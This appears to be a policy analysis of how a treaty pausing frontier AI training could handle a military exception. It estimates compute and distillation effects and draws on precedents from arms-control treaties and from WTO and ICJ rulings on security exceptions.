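An exempt programme could also use distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger existing one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance using 3 per cent of the original training computation. This is one reason catching up takes so much less computation than leading. Distillation would help an exempt programme reach the level of the best models from before the moratorium, but would help less in surpassing them.

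For planning, a threefold gain seems a sensible low estimate, and a tenfold gain seems a serious possibility. The gain would be smaller if the research restrictions in the MIRI draft also bound military laboratories. Without those restrictions, a laboratory might use AI to do its research. Tadepalli models this with the number of chips and researchers held constant, roughly as in a capped exempt programme, and progress still kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, and the model leaves out shortages of computation for experiments and training, which a cap would make worse. Even so, a drafter can't assume that a cap on chips would hold capability steady.

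### How exempt training spreads

Even if an exempt training run stayed within its allowance, the resulting model might be used for other purposes. The most useful models are general, so one that can find flaws in an enemy's software can also write a payroll system. The Pentagon already uses commercial models across this range. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Grok now run in the Maven Smart System, a classified platform for intelligence and targeting. Military versions of the same two products handle sensitive but unclassified information. Most military work is unclassified and consists largely of routine personnel, logistics and contracting documents (Fortune, 2026).

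Military and civilian work also overlap within companies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and these became the basis of tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information. If one of these companies carried out an exempt run, its staff would learn which data mixtures and training methods worked, and many of those staff would also work on its civilian models.

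Public information about classified models so far is about adapting existing models. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which supplied the secure software and cloud. Biddle reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". A developer could probably provide that by post-training an existing model.

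In March 2026, according to The Decoder, the Pentagon was discussing a larger step, in which companies would train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres, after trials with unclassified data. Models on classified networks could until then read secret documents but not learn from them. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* adds that the Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data, and that company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. There is no public evidence that either country's military has pre-trained a frontier model of its own, though a secret programme might not leave any.

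Most AI knowledge now passes from civilian laboratories to the military, because the civilian laboratories are ahead. A moratorium with a military exception would reverse that direction, since only the exempt programme would have new frontier models and civilian companies would have strong reason to want its findings.

That knowledge could spread in several ways. Someone could copy the model. Barnett puts the parameters of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. A company could also distil an exempt model into a smaller one without holding a copy, and keep the smaller model's training run within the treaty's limit. Researchers could also take what they know to new jobs. Security rules can protect the classified data, but it is much harder to stop someone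 from remembering that a particular training method worked.

Classification would slow the spread, and an agency with a valuable offensive model would want to guard it. But the government could also decide to share the model, for example to help its own companies. Ending the exception later would not undo the spread because, as Barnett argues, a state that has deleted every copy of a model may be unable to prove it to others.

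### Which military uses need frontier training

One objection is that armies have little use for such large runs. Much of the AI that has changed warfare is narrow. Project Maven began in 2017 with convolutional neural networks, which recognise objects in images, according to *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a survey of military AI from Harvard's Belfer Center. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) note in *Mind the Gap* that Gospel and Lavender, which Israel has used to select targets in Gaza, are not general-purpose models, and that models built for one military task can do it better than general ones. Training a standard image-recognition network takes something like 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could complete in under half an hour. The MIRI draft would not require a cluster that small to be registered.

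The reply is right about those systems, and this weakens the case for a wide exception. It also means that a training moratorium would barely affect automated targeting, the main worry of Khlaaf and colleagues. But the reply is less accurate about the present, since Maven's users now work with ChatGPT and Grok.

For tasks that do need a general model, adapting an existing one is often enough, and a common rule of thumb gives the cost:

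training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An intelligence agency that retrained a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens (pieces of text, on average a bit shorter than a word) of classified reports would need about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below even the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft requires reporting, and sixteen H100s could finish in about eight days. Chinese researchers adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama for military intelligence using 100,000 records. Even if each record had 1,000 tokens, one pass through the data would take only 8 × 10^18 FLOP.

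If the agency trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on bulk data, it would have to report the run at about 24 billion tokens and would reach the draft's ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP at about 240 billion. Training on years of intercepted communications could well exceed that limit, and so could reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. Ho says there is too little public data on post-training to work out a trend in its cost.

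| Military need | What could meet it | Need for a run above the limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognising objects in drone and satellite images | Narrow models | None |
| Planning supplies and predicting equipment failures | Narrow models and older planning software | None |
| Navigation for drones and swarms | Small models that fit on the vehicle | None |
| Personnel, contracting and other paperwork | Existing general models | None |
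| War games and simulations | Existing general models | Little |
| Analysing classified reports | Existing models, post-trained on secret data | Only with very large data sets |
| Cyber operations against well-defended targets | Existing models at first, later perhaps new ones | Likely to grow |
| Weapons research that needs new scientific ideas | Narrow scientific models for some of it | Possible |
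| A general model better than a rival's | A new frontier model | Certain |

In a Chinese example of war-gaming, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used one of DeepSeek's models to generate military simulations, according to the Belfer Center. A moratorium on training would leave that model in use.

For much everyday work, the military's problem is access to models rather than their quality, so a larger training run would not fix it. An American official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home produced the same amount as four hours on government systems, partly because the Pentagon's own platform did not let staff build AI agents.

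The need in the last row of the table is the hardest to meet. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that relying on one supplier had been a mistake, because its model might have failed to keep up "with the frontier". That concern is about falling behind others, so if a moratorium really stopped everyone, the Pentagon could keep up without training anything. It would need a new general model only if a rival trained one, whether in secret, outside the treaty or under an exception of its own.

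A better model might be useful for cyber operations and weapons research even if no rival had one, so these uses are the most plausible grounds for an exempt run above the limit. A military would want the most capable general model it could get for them, so the strongest case for an exception supports a very large training run.

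## Choosing what the exception covers: lessons from earlier treaties

Drafters can define exempt military training by actor (only the armed forces may train), by purpose (anyone may train for defence), by quantity (up to a set number of FLOP) or by facility (only in a named data centre). Most real clauses combine two or more of these. Treaties on biological, nuclear and chemical weapons and on landmines have used purpose, quantity and facility, and governments have decades of experience with such clauses. Two recent texts on AI come closest to an exemption by actor.

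### Security agencies and their contractors

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act (as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) leaves member states' powers over national security untouched and exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Both exclusions apply "regardless of the type of entity" doing the work, so a contractor gets the same treatment as a ministry. An exclusion that covered only military and intelligence agencies would have been of little use to them, since companies build most of their software.

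*Recital 24* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies the exclusion of military and national-security uses partly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state and that public international law already governs military action.

The word "exclusively" deals with dual-use systems, at least on paper. A company that sells the same image-recognition product to an army and to the police must follow the Act. If an army adapts a civilian product, the Act does not cover the army's own use. If a military system goes into civilian use, the Act applies from then on.

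Several of the exclusion's boundaries remain unclear. While the law was still a draft, ECNL (2022), a European civil-society group, asked whether "military" activity included peacekeeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism. The final Act does not define the word. According to a post on Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, national security, which the Act excludes, is also hard to separate in practice from public security, which it covers. An interior ministry might use the same face-recognition system to track foreign agents and find burglars. The post also says that the exclusion conflicts with EU case law. In 2020, for example, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applied when governments made telecoms companies keep customer data for the security services.

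The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is looser. Under Article 3(2), a state need not apply the convention to activities "related to" the protection of its national security interests, a far broader term than "exclusively". Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". The activities must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its proposal for an EU decision on the convention. The convention also excludes national defence entirely, without that condition.

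Neither the convention nor the AI Act is a strong precedent for exempting military training, because neither regulates training much. The convention excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The AI Act has a similar exclusion for research and development before a product reaches the market. Both texts mainly regulate the use of AI, so if police start using a military system, regulators can begin enforcing the rules then. Under a moratorium, that would be too late, because the prohibited training would already have happened.

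An exception based on who does the training would also be easy to stretch. Google and OpenAI already work for the Pentagon, and Chinese policy mixes civilian and military research. If the exception covered any company that a defence ministry had hired, a government could exempt a whole industry with a few contracts. If it covered only government employees in government buildings, outsiders could check it more easily, but the companies with the expertise would have to lend their staff to the ministry.

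### Biological weapons and the peaceful purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The exception makes sense because anyone who wants to make an anthrax vaccine needs anthrax. But the treaty set no numerical limits and provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

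In 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for making vaccines and other medical products. It did some of that work, but it also ran most of a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites and developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no way to check. The West learned how large Biopreparat was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

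American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts said the work was defensive, and the visitors could not disprove this by asking questions. They learned more from the equipment, which included fermenters far too large for the stated research and a steel chamber for testing explosives.

The same thing happened in Iraq, where UN inspectors had much stronger powers after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq denied having made biological weapons. The inspectors found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, although its hospitals used only around 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological weapons agents.

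A numerical limit with no inspectors would probably have failed to stop Biopreparat too, so the treaty's wording alone is not to blame. But the Iraqi case suggests that even good inspectors get most of their evidence by comparing amounts with the stated purpose, which requires some idea of what a reasonable amount would be.

Honest states also have trouble with the purpose test. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts. The government said it needed to understand the threat. Some arms-control lawyers thought the bomb broke the treaty, which bans weapons designed to deliver germs whatever the reason for building them. The treaty still has no inspectorate. In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats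 and would expose American biodefence and commercial secrets.

A purpose test would be at least as weak for AI. To defend a network, a model must find the flaws an attacker would use, so a cyber command could truthfully describe almost any large training run as protective. There is also no AI equivalent of the figure of 200 kilograms a year, because nobody can say how many FLOP a reasonable defensive programme needs. Models trained with more computation are usually better at defence.

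### Uranium for submarines

The nuclear exception is closer to what a defence ministry might ask for, because it explicitly lets states take a dangerous material out of inspection for military use. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The treaty forbids those states to build bombs, but it does not forbid nuclear-powered submarines. Navies don't want inspectors near their reactors, so paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement from the early 1970s (INFCIRC/153) lets states take the submarine fuel out of inspection.

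The state must first tell the agency what it is doing, and make clear that it has not promised to use the nuclear material only peacefully and will not use it for nuclear weapons while inspection is suspended. The state and the agency then make an arrangement that specifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards do not apply. Safeguards return as soon as the material goes back to peaceful use. Throughout, the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of its uninspected material, and of any exports.

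The IAEA has to agree only to the arrangement's timing, procedures and reporting, and its agreement may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". So it can ask how much uranium is going into the navy's programme and when it will come back, but it may not judge whether the navy needs the uranium.

The same document contains a much stricter exemption for small amounts. At a state's request, the IAEA must exempt up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium, for any use. To count uranium towards this limit, its weight is multiplied by its enrichment *e* (as a fraction) if it is enriched to 20 per cent or more, and by 5*e*² if it is less enriched. A state could have about 1.08 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93 per cent exempted, or 80 kilograms enriched to 5 per cent. Either is well below what a bomb requires. The IAEA's usual yardstick is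 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium.

Paragraph 14 sets no limit on the amount of nuclear material it covers. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, warns that three planned submarine programmes will together involve several thousand kilograms of uranium, some of it weapons-grade. The paragraph also defines its purpose loosely. States usually take it to mean submarines, but according to InDepthNews, no NPT conference or IAEA board has ever defined a permitted military activity, and reactors for military bases or spacecraft might also qualify.

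No state has yet taken material out of safeguards this way. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s and gave them up, according to the VCDNP (2021), a research centre in Vienna. The current cases are Australia, Brazil and South Korea. (The United States and China do not need paragraph 14, because the NPT recognises them as nuclear-weapon states and they choose which of their sites to offer for inspection.)

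Australia announced in 2021 that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help under the AUKUS pact. The reactors will arrive as complete, welded units. Australia gave the IAEA preliminary designs for the new facilities in March 2023, and inspectors visited a naval base and the planned construction site that May. They have since taken environmental samples and studied satellite images, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion: Australia* (2024). Australia and the IAEA were still discussing how long the arrangement would last and exactly when normal inspection would resume. In June 2026, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, said in *Agenda item 11* that the talks were continuing.

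Brazil is designing its own reactor and will make the fuel in plants that inspectors already visit. It has a separate agreement with the IAEA, Argentina and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspectorate, in which Article 13 replaces paragraph 14. Article 13 names submarines explicitly and provides for "special procedures" rather than switching safeguards off. Talks on these procedures began in May 2022, and by September 2024 the parties had tested a way for inspectors to check the design of the land-based prototype without seeing sensitive parts (IAEA, *Naval nuclear propulsion: Brazil*, 2024). Brazil (2026) told that year's NPT review conference that it would use low-enriched uranium and that the programme posed no proliferation risk. The parties have plenty of time to finish the procedures. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) puts the submarine 13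 years behind schedule.

South Korea joined them after the United States approved its submarine plan in November 2025. It formally notified the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). In its first report on the programme, in November 2026, the agency said it was satisfied with Seoul's cooperation, and the talks will continue in 2027, the South Korean site Pressian reported.

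At the IAEA board meeting on 18 November, China's ambassador argued that the board and all member states, not only the agency and Seoul, should decide how the agency would monitor South Korea's naval fuel. The United States replied that the IAEA already had the authority to negotiate, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026), a Voice of America story. Each side has some support. Paragraph 14 doesn't mention the board, but the VCDNP found that in 1978 the agency's director general told Australia, which had asked as a uranium exporter, that any arrangement would go to the board. The director general still promises to send finished arrangements to the board "for appropriate action", but nobody has established whether the board can refuse them.

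The main criticism of AUKUS is about precedent. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2021) expressed no real concern that Australia would misuse the uranium, but warned that a later state could use a naval programme as cover for building a bomb. Another Carnegie piece named Iran as the most worrying candidate. The risk, known as breakout, is that a state could enrich uranium to weapons grade, legally remove it from inspection, and then need only a short time to build a weapon.

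The best feature of paragraph 14 for an AI treaty is that it suspends inspection for only one activity. The uranium is under safeguards until it enters the naval programme and again when it leaves. A moratorium could similarly keep a data centre under inspection before and after an exempt training run. However, chips look the same after a run as before, whereas reactor fuel changes measurably with use, and the model that the run produces does not have to be submitted for inspection afterwards.

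Negotiating a tailor-made arrangement would also be too slow for AI training. Australia and the IAEA have been talking for five years, which matters little because the first Australian-built submarine is not due until the early 2040s. A training run takes a few months, and a government that thought it needed one urgently would not wait years for an agreement. The treaty itself would therefore have to contain the procedures.

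### One tonne and one small plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines its exception first by purpose. It lets states make toxic chemicals for purposes such as industry, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, in types and quantities consistent with those purposes. For the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and VX, it adds numerical limits. A state may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in any year.

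The treaty also limits where a state may make them:

| Place | Most it may make in a year | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One "single small-scale facility" | Whatever keeps the state within one tonne | Declaration and inspection |
| One other site for protective work | 10 kg | Declaration and inspection |
| Other approved sites for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg each | Declaration and inspection |
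| Laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Under 100 g each | None |

At the small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. An inspector can measure a vessel in a few minutes. Because of these limits, a government that wanted to cheat there would have to bring in new equipment or run the existing equipment for a suspiciously long time. States must also report each year what they made, used and stored, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, can check those figures against the plant's records and stocks. The treaty has rules for protecting secrets in that process.

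One tonne of VX is in theory a hundred million lethal doses, since about 10 milligrams on the skin can kill an adult. But armies planned to spread such agents over whole battlefields, and would have lost nearly all of what they released to the wind and the ground. The United States declared a stockpile of roughly 28,000 tonnes and Russia one of 40,000. Compared with those stockpiles, one tonne has little military use beyond testing gas masks.

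The declared system has worked well. States have declared only a few dozen sites of the kinds in the table, few enough for the OPCW to inspect regularly, and the United States finished destroying the world's last declared stockpile in July 2023. The serious violations happened outside this system. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but UN and OPCW investigators concluded that its forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. In Salisbury in 2018, attackers whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used a nerve agent carried in a perfume bottle, an amount too small for any limit in tonnes to restrict.

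The same treaty's exception for law enforcement is looser, and it shows the value of numerical limits. States may use some less dangerous chemicals for this purpose, with no limit in tonnes. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants held more than 800 hostages. Over 120 hostages died, nearly all from the gas. Governments argued for years about whether the treaty allowed such chemicals. In 2021 a majority of the members finally decided, over Russia's opposition, that spraying them was not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

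### Mines kept for training

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans anti-personnel landmines but lets states keep some to develop and teach methods of detecting and clearing them. States may keep no more than the "minimum number absolutely necessary", but each state decides what that number is, and no inspector counts the mines. During the negotiations, many delegations said they understood the phrase to mean hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands, but they left the figure out of the text.

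Some governments interpreted necessity broadly. Turkey, Brazil and Bangladesh each kept well over 10,000 mines in the early years. Others kept none and still trained their deminers. Worldwide, retained stocks rose above 200,000 mines in the mid-2000s and have since fallen well below that.

Annual reporting seems to explain much of the fall in retained mines. States must declare the number and type of mines they keep, and *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly report by campaigners, compares the figures. Training uses up mines, so a stock that stays the same for years is probably not being used for training. The *Monitor* has repeatedly named countries whose numbers did not change. Several states then reduced their stocks, and Thailand destroyed its last retained mines in 2019. A vague limit combined with public numbers worked better than one might expect, although the stocks also had little military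 value and were easy to give up.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 and left the landmine treaty, having decided after Russia's invasion of Ukraine that they needed mines again. They did not try to stretch the treaty's training allowance. A few thousand mines for teaching would not have defended a border. A narrow exception can avoid being abused partly because it is useless for large-scale defense, but for the same reason it does nothing to keep a state that fears attack in the treaty.

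### Carrying the limits over to training runs

Quantity and facility limits worked best where inspectors could check a declared number against something physical. They could weigh a chemical or measure a tank without judging what the government intended to do with it. The nearest equivalents for AI are chips and how long they run.

| Limit | What outsiders could check in earlier treaties | What happens with a training run |
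| --- | --- | --- |
| Actor | Whether the state had hired the company | A government can hire any company |
| Purpose | Little, unless they also knew the quantities | A general model fits almost any stated purpose |
| Quantity | Tonnes or kilograms against a declaration | Inspectors could count FLOP, but not copies of the model |
| Facility | Equipment, stocks and records on site | Inspectors could count chips, but the model can leave the site |

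The chemical treaty's tank limit translates quite directly into a limit on chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A facility with 800 of them could do about 10^25 FLOP a year, and an inspector could roughly check that ceiling by counting chips. To be safe, drafters would have to allow for better use of the hardware. At full utilisation, 320 chips could reach the same total, or about 160 if they also ran at 8-bit precision. The ceiling also holds only if the facility cannot use computing power from other data centres.

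A yearly allowance would not be enough by itself, because training accumulates from one year to the next. A laboratory that uses up its sarin in tests has none left to add to next year's production, but a developer can save a model's parameters and resume training under the next allowance. Three years at 10^25 FLOP per year can therefore produce one model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training. The limit would have to apply to the total training behind each model, including the training of earlier models it was built from. Distillation makes that total hard to count, because it does not reuse the earlier model's parameters.

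Algorithmic progress raises a similar problem, which the IAEA's approach could partly solve. Its formula counts a kilogram of highly enriched uranium for more than a kilogram of weakly enriched uranium, and an AI treaty could likewise count a FLOP for more as algorithms improve. But a laboratory can measure the enrichment of a sample precisely, while estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency differ widely. If efficiency tripled each year, an allowance of 10^25 FLOP would shrink to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years. If it rose tenfold each year, the allowance would shrink to 10^23 over the same period. The parties would have to agree on a rate in advance, knowing that it would probably be wrong.

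Copying is harder to deal with. A ceiling of one tonne limits harm because each use of the agent consumes some of it, and because a second tonne takes as much work to make as the first. A state can copy a model in a few minutes and then run it in any number of places at once. A rival that inspects the facility after an exempt run would learn little about where the model is now. So a limit on quantity can roughly control how capable the exempt model becomes, but not how widely the state uses it. To limit its spread, drafters would have to rely on promises about purpose, such as a promise never to give the model to civilian companies, and these would have all the weaknesses that such promises had in the biological treaty.

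The chemical treaty also had an advantage that AI may lack. Laboratories can test protective equipment with far less nerve agent than would be useful in war, so negotiators could set a ceiling between the two amounts. A similar ceiling could work for some military AI training. Retraining an existing model on classified reports can stay far below the MIRI draft's limits, and a fixed allowance for such work would not let anyone build a new frontier model. But any ceiling high enough to train a new cyber model would also be high enough to defeat the moratorium.

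## Deciding who judges whether an exception is justified

Even when an exception is carefully defined, states will sometimes disagree about whether a training run fits it. The treaty can let the invoking state decide or let someone else review the decision. Trade law has the most rulings on this question. Its security exception, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), dates from 1947, and World Trade Organization (WTO) panels have ruled on its wording several times since 2019.

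### The wording of Article XXI

Paragraph (a) lets a state withhold any information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) protects action under the UN Charter to keep the peace. Nearly all the litigation concerns paragraph (b), which lets a state take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three circumstances:

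- The action relates to fissionable materials or the materials they come from.
- It relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment.
- The state takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

This list is closed, so a government with another security concern, such as the decline of its shipyards in peacetime, cannot use the exception unless its measure fits one of the three circumstances.

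Lawyers disagree about which parts of the exception the words "which it considers" apply to. They might apply only to "necessary", so that the state decides what it needs to do but a panel decides whether the interest and the emergency are real. They might also apply to "essential security interests". Under the widest reading, they apply to the list of circumstances too, which leaves a panel nothing to review.

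For about 70 years, no trade panel settled who judges whether a security exception is justified, partly because governments rarely brought such cases. When Nicaragua complained about the American trade embargo of 1985, the United States agreed to a panel only if the panel would not examine the security justification. The panel concluded in 1986 that it could not find the United States either in compliance with the GATT or in breach of it, and it made no recommendation.

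### How Russia won in 2019

In 2016 Russia stopped Ukrainian lorries and trains from crossing its territory directly to Kazakhstan, and later to Kyrgyzstan. Goods had to enter through Belarus under seal, and Russia barred some of them altogether. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia replied that no panel could review its measures because it had invoked Article XXI(b)(iii), the clause on war and emergencies. The United States, taking part as a third party, agreed.

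The panel disagreed in April 2019. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report*, a post on the international economic law site IELP Blog, reproduces the main paragraphs. The panel first held that a state must "objectively" meet one of the listed circumstances. Whether a country is at war is a matter of fact, and the list would not limit governments if each could decide for itself that it met one of the circumstances. The drafting history supported this reading. In 1947 an American delegate had told the other drafters that too broad an exception would let countries protect their industries under the guise of security.

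The panel then defined an emergency to include armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", and general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify unless they also raise defence or public-order concerns. The panel found that relations between Russia and Ukraine had met this definition since 2014, and cited UN resolutions about the conflict and other countries' sanctions on Russia. The panel considered it irrelevant who had caused the emergency.

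Russia had more freedom in defining its essential security interests, but had to do so in good faith. A state may not relabel a trade interest as a security interest. It must describe the interest in enough detail to show that it is genuine, and must give more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict. Good faith also applies to the link between the interest and the measure, but there the panel asked only for "a minimum requirement of plausibility", meaning that the measure must not be implausible as a way to protect the interest. The panel let Russia decide whether the measure was necessary.

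| Element | Who decides | Test | Finding on Russia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War, emergency or another listed circumstance | The panel | Objective facts | Emergency since 2014 |
| Essential security interests | The state | Good faith, with enough detail | Barely enough detail |
| Link between measure and interest | The state | Not implausible | Met |
| Necessity | The state | None | Not reviewed |

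Russia had explained very little. It referred to a publicly known emergency in 2014 that affected the security of its border with Ukraine, and it avoided describing the conflict. The panel accepted this because the situation was so close to war that the interests at stake were obvious, and restrictions on traffic across that border were a plausible way to protect them. Russia therefore won, although the panel thought Ukraine had shown that Russia breached its ordinary obligations. Neither side appealed, and the WTO's members adopted the report the same month.

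A government that wants an exception should find this result fairly reassuring. Russia lost the argument about jurisdiction, but it kept its restrictions and did not have to reveal any secrets.

### Rulings against Saudi Arabia and the United States

The next case showed that a government can fail the plausibility test. Saudi Arabia cut off relations with Qatar in June 2017. A pirate broadcaster called beoutQ then began showing the programmes of beIN, a Qatari sports network, to Saudi viewers. Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, whose security exception uses the same words as the GATT's. In June 2020 the panel found that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia could plausibly protect itself by ending contact with Qataris, even though this kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers. But the panel saw no connection between the country's security and its refusal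 to prosecute the pirates, so the exception did not cover that refusal.

Two and a half years later, in December 2022, the United States lost on the earlier step. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey had complained about its tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The United States argued that a worldwide excess of steel-making capacity threatened its domestic producers. The panels held that this was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations, so they never reached the question of plausibility.

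Later that month another panel ruled on an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong be marked "China", which the United States had introduced in 2020 after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory. The panel took American concerns about Hong Kong seriously, but held that an emergency means a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. It found that the situation did not qualify because the United States was still trading and cooperating with Hong Kong and China in many fields.

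None of these losses took full legal effect. WTO members do not adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, has lacked enough judges since December 2019 because the United States blocks appointments. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* describes a blockade that has lasted six years. Saudi Arabia appealed in 2020, and Qatar agreed in 2022 not to pursue the ruling after the two countries reconciled. The United States appealed in January 2023 and said the rulings would not lead it to remove its tariffs. In 2025 it doubled the steel tariff to 50 per cent. Of these reports, WTO members have so far adopted only the Russian one.

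### The International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has dealt with similar clauses in treaties outside trade law. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it considered a 1956 friendship treaty that allowed measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The judges noted that this clause, unlike Article XXI of the GATT, lacked the words "it considers", so they decided for themselves whether American measures had been necessary. They held that neither the mining of Nicaragua's ports nor the trade embargo was. The wording of an exception can therefore greatly affect how much a court will review. The judgment had little effect on American policy. The United States had withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

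In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), Djibouti had asked for a French court file on the death of a French judge. A clause in their treaty let France refuse if France itself considered that sending the file might harm its security or other essential interests. The ICJ held that France still had to use this discretion in good faith, and it accepted the refusal because the file contained intelligence documents. But the treaty also required reasons, and France had given none in its letter. The Court added that citing the clause alone would not have been enough, and that a brief explanation lets a state show its good faith. This is a useful precedent for an AI treaty, because a duty to give reasons is easy for a government to meet and gives a reviewer something to examine.

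*Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) is the closest of the three to a training moratorium. Members of the whaling convention agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling, but the convention lets any government issue its own nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and set whatever limits on numbers it "thinks fit". Australia sued Japan for issuing such permits for a programme that aimed to kill around 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year.

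Japan accepted some ICJ review of the permits but argued for a great deal of deference. The Court held that a government's own view could not settle whether a programme was for scientific research. It asked whether the programme's design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, without judging Japan's motives. Japan had hardly studied whether it could use non-lethal methods, and it could not properly explain its sample sizes. It also kept its targets unchanged in years when it caught far fewer whales, yet described the research as on course. By twelve votes to four, the judges ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

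The Court could examine all this because Japan had published a research plan and reported its catches. Japan obeyed the order, but in the 2015–16 season it began a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales. It left the convention in 2019.

### The American case against review

The American argument that Article XXI is wholly self-judging starts from the text. On this reading, "which it considers" applies to the whole sentence, including the list of circumstances at the end. The obvious objection is that this would make the list redundant. American lawyers reply that the list still guides a government's own judgement.

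In a December 2025 paper on WTO reform, the United States argued that deciding what a country's security interests are, whether they are essential and what is needed to protect them involves "subjective assessments that only a Member may make". It asked for a shared understanding that would stop panels from second-guessing governments. In March 2026, three days before a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, it asked in a second paper for an "authoritative interpretation", which WTO members can adopt by a three-quarters majority (125 of 166).

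Under the proposed terms quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, each state would decide both whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. The panel would only record that the state had invoked the exception. That would reverse the first step of the Russian ruling and bring back something like the empty report of 1986.

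The March paper also called litigation over security futile, because no ruling changes a government's mind about what it needs. The steel tariffs fit that claim, but partly because the United States had blocked the appointment of the judges who would have heard its appeal. Japan, by contrast, revoked its whaling permits when it lost its case, though whaling matters much less to a government than defence.

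The Biden administration had proposed a similar interpretation in December 2024. Under it, a government harmed by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" claim, asking to rebalance the bargain without arguing that the measure was illegal. IELP Blog asked whether the Trump administration still supported this remedy, since the March proposal does not mention it. The remedy suits tariffs because a country can answer one tariff with another of similar value, but the obvious equivalent for a training run is a second training run.

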